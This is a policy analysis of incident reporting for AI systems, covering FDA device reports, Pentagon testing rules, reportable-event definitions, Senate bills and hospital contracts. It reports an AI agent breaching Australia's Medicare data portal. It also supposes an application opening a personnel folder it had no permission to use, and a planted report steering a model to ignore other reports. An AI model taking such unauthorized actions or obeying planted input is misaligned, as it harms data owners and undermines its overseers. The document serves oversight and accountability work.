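*Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley, Krevat and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 429 reports about AI devices. Handley and colleagues judged that 108 of them, about a quarter, described a problem potentially related to the AI. Another 148, more than a third, contained too little information to tell whether the AI had played a part.

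*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined adverse-event reports for roughly 950 AI devices. A handful of products accounted for almost all the reports. Babic and colleagues concluded that the existing system is insufficient for assessing the safety and effectiveness of AI devices. The other products may have been safe, but they would also have had few reports if doctors didn't connect missed diagnoses with the software.

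Recalls are another source of information about problems after purchase. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorization. Buyers should therefore watch a new product most closely in its first year. However, a recall of an AI device can concern a fault unrelated to its AI.

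None of these studies can count errors that nobody reported. The definition of a malfunction, a failure to meet specifications or perform as intended, can also exclude errors. The bedside monitor in the earlier example catches 90% of episodes, so when it misses one of the other 10%, it is arguably working as specified. The manufacturer would still have to report a death to which the miss may have contributed, but a harmless miss might never enter the database. If sensitivity fell to 85%, each extra miss would look like the expected ones, and only a count of misses could reveal the decline.

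### Fielded military systems

The Pentagon's AI testing manual deals with such declines more directly. It requires program managers to plan for a system's life after fielding, including the criteria that will trigger new operational tests and performance reports. Test plans must include a way to monitor changes in the system's design or surroundings, and must name the measures that testers will check again as sensors, data feeds and threats change.

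Testers have to make it possible to detect data drift promptly. Data drift is a change in a model's inputs, and it can cause harm even if the model stays the same. In the earlier example, the discharge tool failed only on scanned medicine lists, which a fifth of patients had, and its overall failure rate was 2%. If a nearby hospital closed and the share of scanned lists rose to two fifths, the failure rate would double to 4%. The hospital could detect this shift by counting scanned lists, before marking any drafts.

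Testers must also support ways to control a fielded system that misbehaves. The manual's examples are automatic alerts, automatic disengagement, and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. For the summarizing application, a safer mode might list every report by source and subject without summarizing any of them. Analysts would have more to read, but no report would be left out. Returning to an earlier version of a hosted model is less dependable because the supplier may have retired that version.

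The manual doesn't specify the triggers and doesn't apply to generative AI, but the intelligence staff could still copy the approach. They might retest the application when a new type of source exceeds 10% of the night's reports, when analysts find two missed priority reports in a month, or when the supplier announces a new version, which needs a regression test anyway.

The assessments that Congress ordered in December 2025 may not reach the staff. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the law's threshold of 500 users a year could leave out some of the most powerful systems. An application used by 30 analysts would fall below that threshold if the Pentagon counted it separately. Basumallik and colleagues also note that the deadline for assessments is January 2028, while new frontier models come out many times a year.

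### What should count as an event

Requiring a report for every wrong answer from a general-purpose model would be useless. At the error rate assumed earlier for GenAI.mil, serious errors alone would produce 2,000 reports a week, and reports of minor errors would make those hard to find. Requiring a report for every malfunction wouldn't work either, because a model without a stated use has no specification to judge it against. The definition of a reportable incident has to start from the application, as the evidence of effectiveness did.

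A first attempt can borrow the FDA's idea of asking what would happen if the failure recurred. An event would be reportable if the application's output, or its failure to produce one:

- caused or contributed to serious harm, or would be likely to if it happened again and nobody caught it, or
- pushed the measured error rate above the limit that the risk owner accepted.

On the earlier figures, the discharge tool omits a medicine in 2% of drafts, or 292 a year at 40 discharges a day. If one in ten of these omissions could seriously hurt the patient, the hospital would have about 29 reportable omissions a year, of which nurses would miss about seven. A report every 12 or 13 days is manageable. The other 263 omissions would still count toward the error rate, but nobody would have to investigate each one.

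Nurses can't be expected to fill out a form every time they fix a draft, but the software can compare the draft with the version the nurse approved and record every medicine the nurse added. With nurses catching three quarters of the omissions, the hospital would expect about 18 such corrections in a month's 1,200 discharges. It could set an alarm at 31 corrections a month. Chance alone would set off the alarm less than once in 20 years, but if the tool's omission rate doubled, there would be about an 80% chance of an alarm in the first month.

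That alarm can miss a rise in omissions if nurses also become less likely to catch them. Suppose the omission rate doubles to 4% while nurses, who have come to trust the tool, catch three in eight omissions instead of six in eight. The expected number of corrections is still 18 a month, but the share of patients who go home with a medicine missing rises from 0.5% to 2.5%, or from one patient every five days to one a day.

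The hospital therefore needs to check the finished instructions too. A pharmacist who rechecked 200 of them a month would expect to find one omission at the original rate and five at the new one. At ten minutes each, the checks would take about 33 hours a month, which is a lot of a pharmacist's time, but the corrections count can't replace them.

The definition is harder to apply to the intelligence staff, because harm is much less visible. A patient who misses a blood thinner may return to the hospital with a clot, but a commander who never hears about a report may make a slightly worse decision, and nobody may ever trace it to the summary. The staff would have to look for omissions deliberately, perhaps by having an analyst read all the original reports one night a week. Omitting a report that bears on the commander's listed priorities would be reportable even if the analyst caught it,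 while omitting a routine weather report would not be.

The definition also misses some events that a buyer would want to know about. Suppose the staff gives its application permission to fetch files, and it opens a personnel folder it had no permission to use. If the summary is perfect and nobody is harmed, the first definition wouldn't require anyone to report the event. The definition should also make any unauthorized action by the application reportable, whatever its effect.

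| Event | Reportable? |
|---|---|
| A draft misspells a street name | No |
| A nurse adds a missing blood thinner | Yes, because it could cause serious harm if nobody caught it |
| A summary omits a routine weather report | No, but it counts toward the error rate |
| A planted report makes the model ignore the others | Yes, because it could hide a priority report |
| The application opens a folder it had no permission to use | Yes, under the added condition |

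The added condition could itself produce too many reports if permissions are vague. An agent told to "find whatever you need" has almost no limits to exceed. Buyers would have to write down what an agent may open, change and send before they could tell when it had exceeded those permissions.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable."

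Under a definition based only on harm, OpenAI might not have had to report a breach with minor effects, but the condition about unauthorized actions would have covered it. Reporting such a breach is better because the system's owner can judge what the agent saw far better than the company whose agent got in.

The delay was at least nine weeks, from the end of June to the start of September, and could have been nearly four months. Evidence can be lost in that time. If a portal keeps its access logs for 60 days, the June entries will be gone by September, and investigators will have to rely on the AI company's own records.

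A reporting deadline would have shortened the delay only if OpenAI had noticed the breach quickly, since such deadlines usually run from discovery. If the company knew within a day, a 72-hour rule would have brought the warning about two months sooner or more. If it first noticed in late August, the rule would have made little difference, and the main failure was in monitoring. A law that sets a deadline from discovery should therefore also require companies to monitor for breaches, because otherwise companies that don't monitor will benefit.

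### The Senate's deadlines

A Senate bill would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to recertify their disclosures every 90 days and to report incidents by set deadlines. Vincent reports that Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed it in October 2026 as the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would cover companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. They would have to report a material vulnerability or worrying conduct within seven days of discovering that the issue is material.

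These deadlines are much shorter than the FDA's 30 days, which makes sense for a security incident because an intruder can keep working while the victim investigates. But the word "material" gives a company room to delay. Its engineers could see an agent evade a safeguard, then spend a month deciding whether the incident was material before the seven days began. The Pentagon could prevent much of this delay by requiring in its regulations a short first notice within 72 hours of any suspected case, with the analysis to follow.

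An earlier bill, the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, has the same deadlines, according to the office of Senator Gillibrand, who introduced it on June 2, 2026. Its detailed definition of concerning behavior covers unauthorized autonomous action, deceptive behavior, evasion of safeguards, and tampering with hidden instructions, filters or update systems. But behavior counts only if the company had not already disclosed it to the Pentagon. A supplier could therefore disclose in general terms that its model sometimes deceives users, then argue that it had already disclosed a particular deception.

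Ordinary errors mostly fall outside that definition. If the model left one priority report out of a summary, the staff would have to argue that the omission posed a significant risk to the Pentagon's operations. The bill's monitoring requirements are stronger. A senior official would have to ensure that the Pentagon had logs, fallback procedures and continuous monitoring before approving AI for uses such as support for lethal targeting.

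The October bill would have done little for Australia, because the reporting duties Vincent describes are owed only to the Pentagon. An agent's breach of a foreign health portal would probably count as worrying conduct, so OpenAI might have had seven days to report it, but the victim would still have depended on someone choosing to pass the news along.

### Whether the deadlines are law

The October bill still appears to be a proposal as of early December 2026. If Congress passed it this month, the Pentagon would have 180 days to write the regulations, so suppliers might have no new duties until mid-2027.

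Similar language could become law sooner through the annual defense bill. Senator Gillibrand's office says in *Gillibrand Highlights Wins In FY2027 Defense Bill* (2026) that the version a Senate committee approved in June requires notice of attempts to steal or compromise AI models the Pentagon uses. Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* describes language Banks worked on for the same bill that would require AI contractors to report potential insider threats.

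The House Armed Services Committee's May draft of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would instead set up a Pentagon program to report, track, analyze and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The program would cover problems that arise in testing, buying and operating AI, so it might include the summarizing application's errors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which one member offered in June, would give AI contractors only voluntary guidance on insider threats.

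By mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's version had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The final text was apparently still open in November, when companies were asking Congress to add a renewal of the cyber threat-sharing law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). A separate November proposal would create a cyber and AI review board and safeguards on federal AI agents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

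### Deadlines a buyer can write

None of these bills would give a private hospital a right to notice, so it has to ask for one in its contract. Rather than copy the Senate's deadlines, it should ask for notice of a dangerous fault within 24 hours and could accept 72 hours for a theft of model weights. Stolen weights are an emergency for the Pentagon but are unlikely to hurt a patient within a week. A newly discovered tendency to double doses could hurt patients in that time, and the hospital would discharge 280 patients in seven days.

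The intelligence staff needs both kinds of notice quickly. A phrase that makes the model ignore other reports would probably count as a material vulnerability, which the October bill gives the supplier seven days to report. The staff could receive seven compromised summaries before hearing about it, even if the supplier recognized the danger at once.

Some early warnings will be wrong, and suppliers will object to issuing them for that reason. A false alarm means about ten hours of extra nursing a day for the hospital. The contract can allow the first notice to be incomplete, as long as it names the affected versions and describes the suspected fault. The risk owner can then decide whether to turn the application off while the supplier investigates.

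The customer also has to notify the supplier of faults, because the supplier can't warn other customers about a fault that the first one fixed without reporting it. The hospital should be free to send the supplier a made-up record that reproduces the fault, so that it can report a missing blood thinner without sending anyone's medical history.
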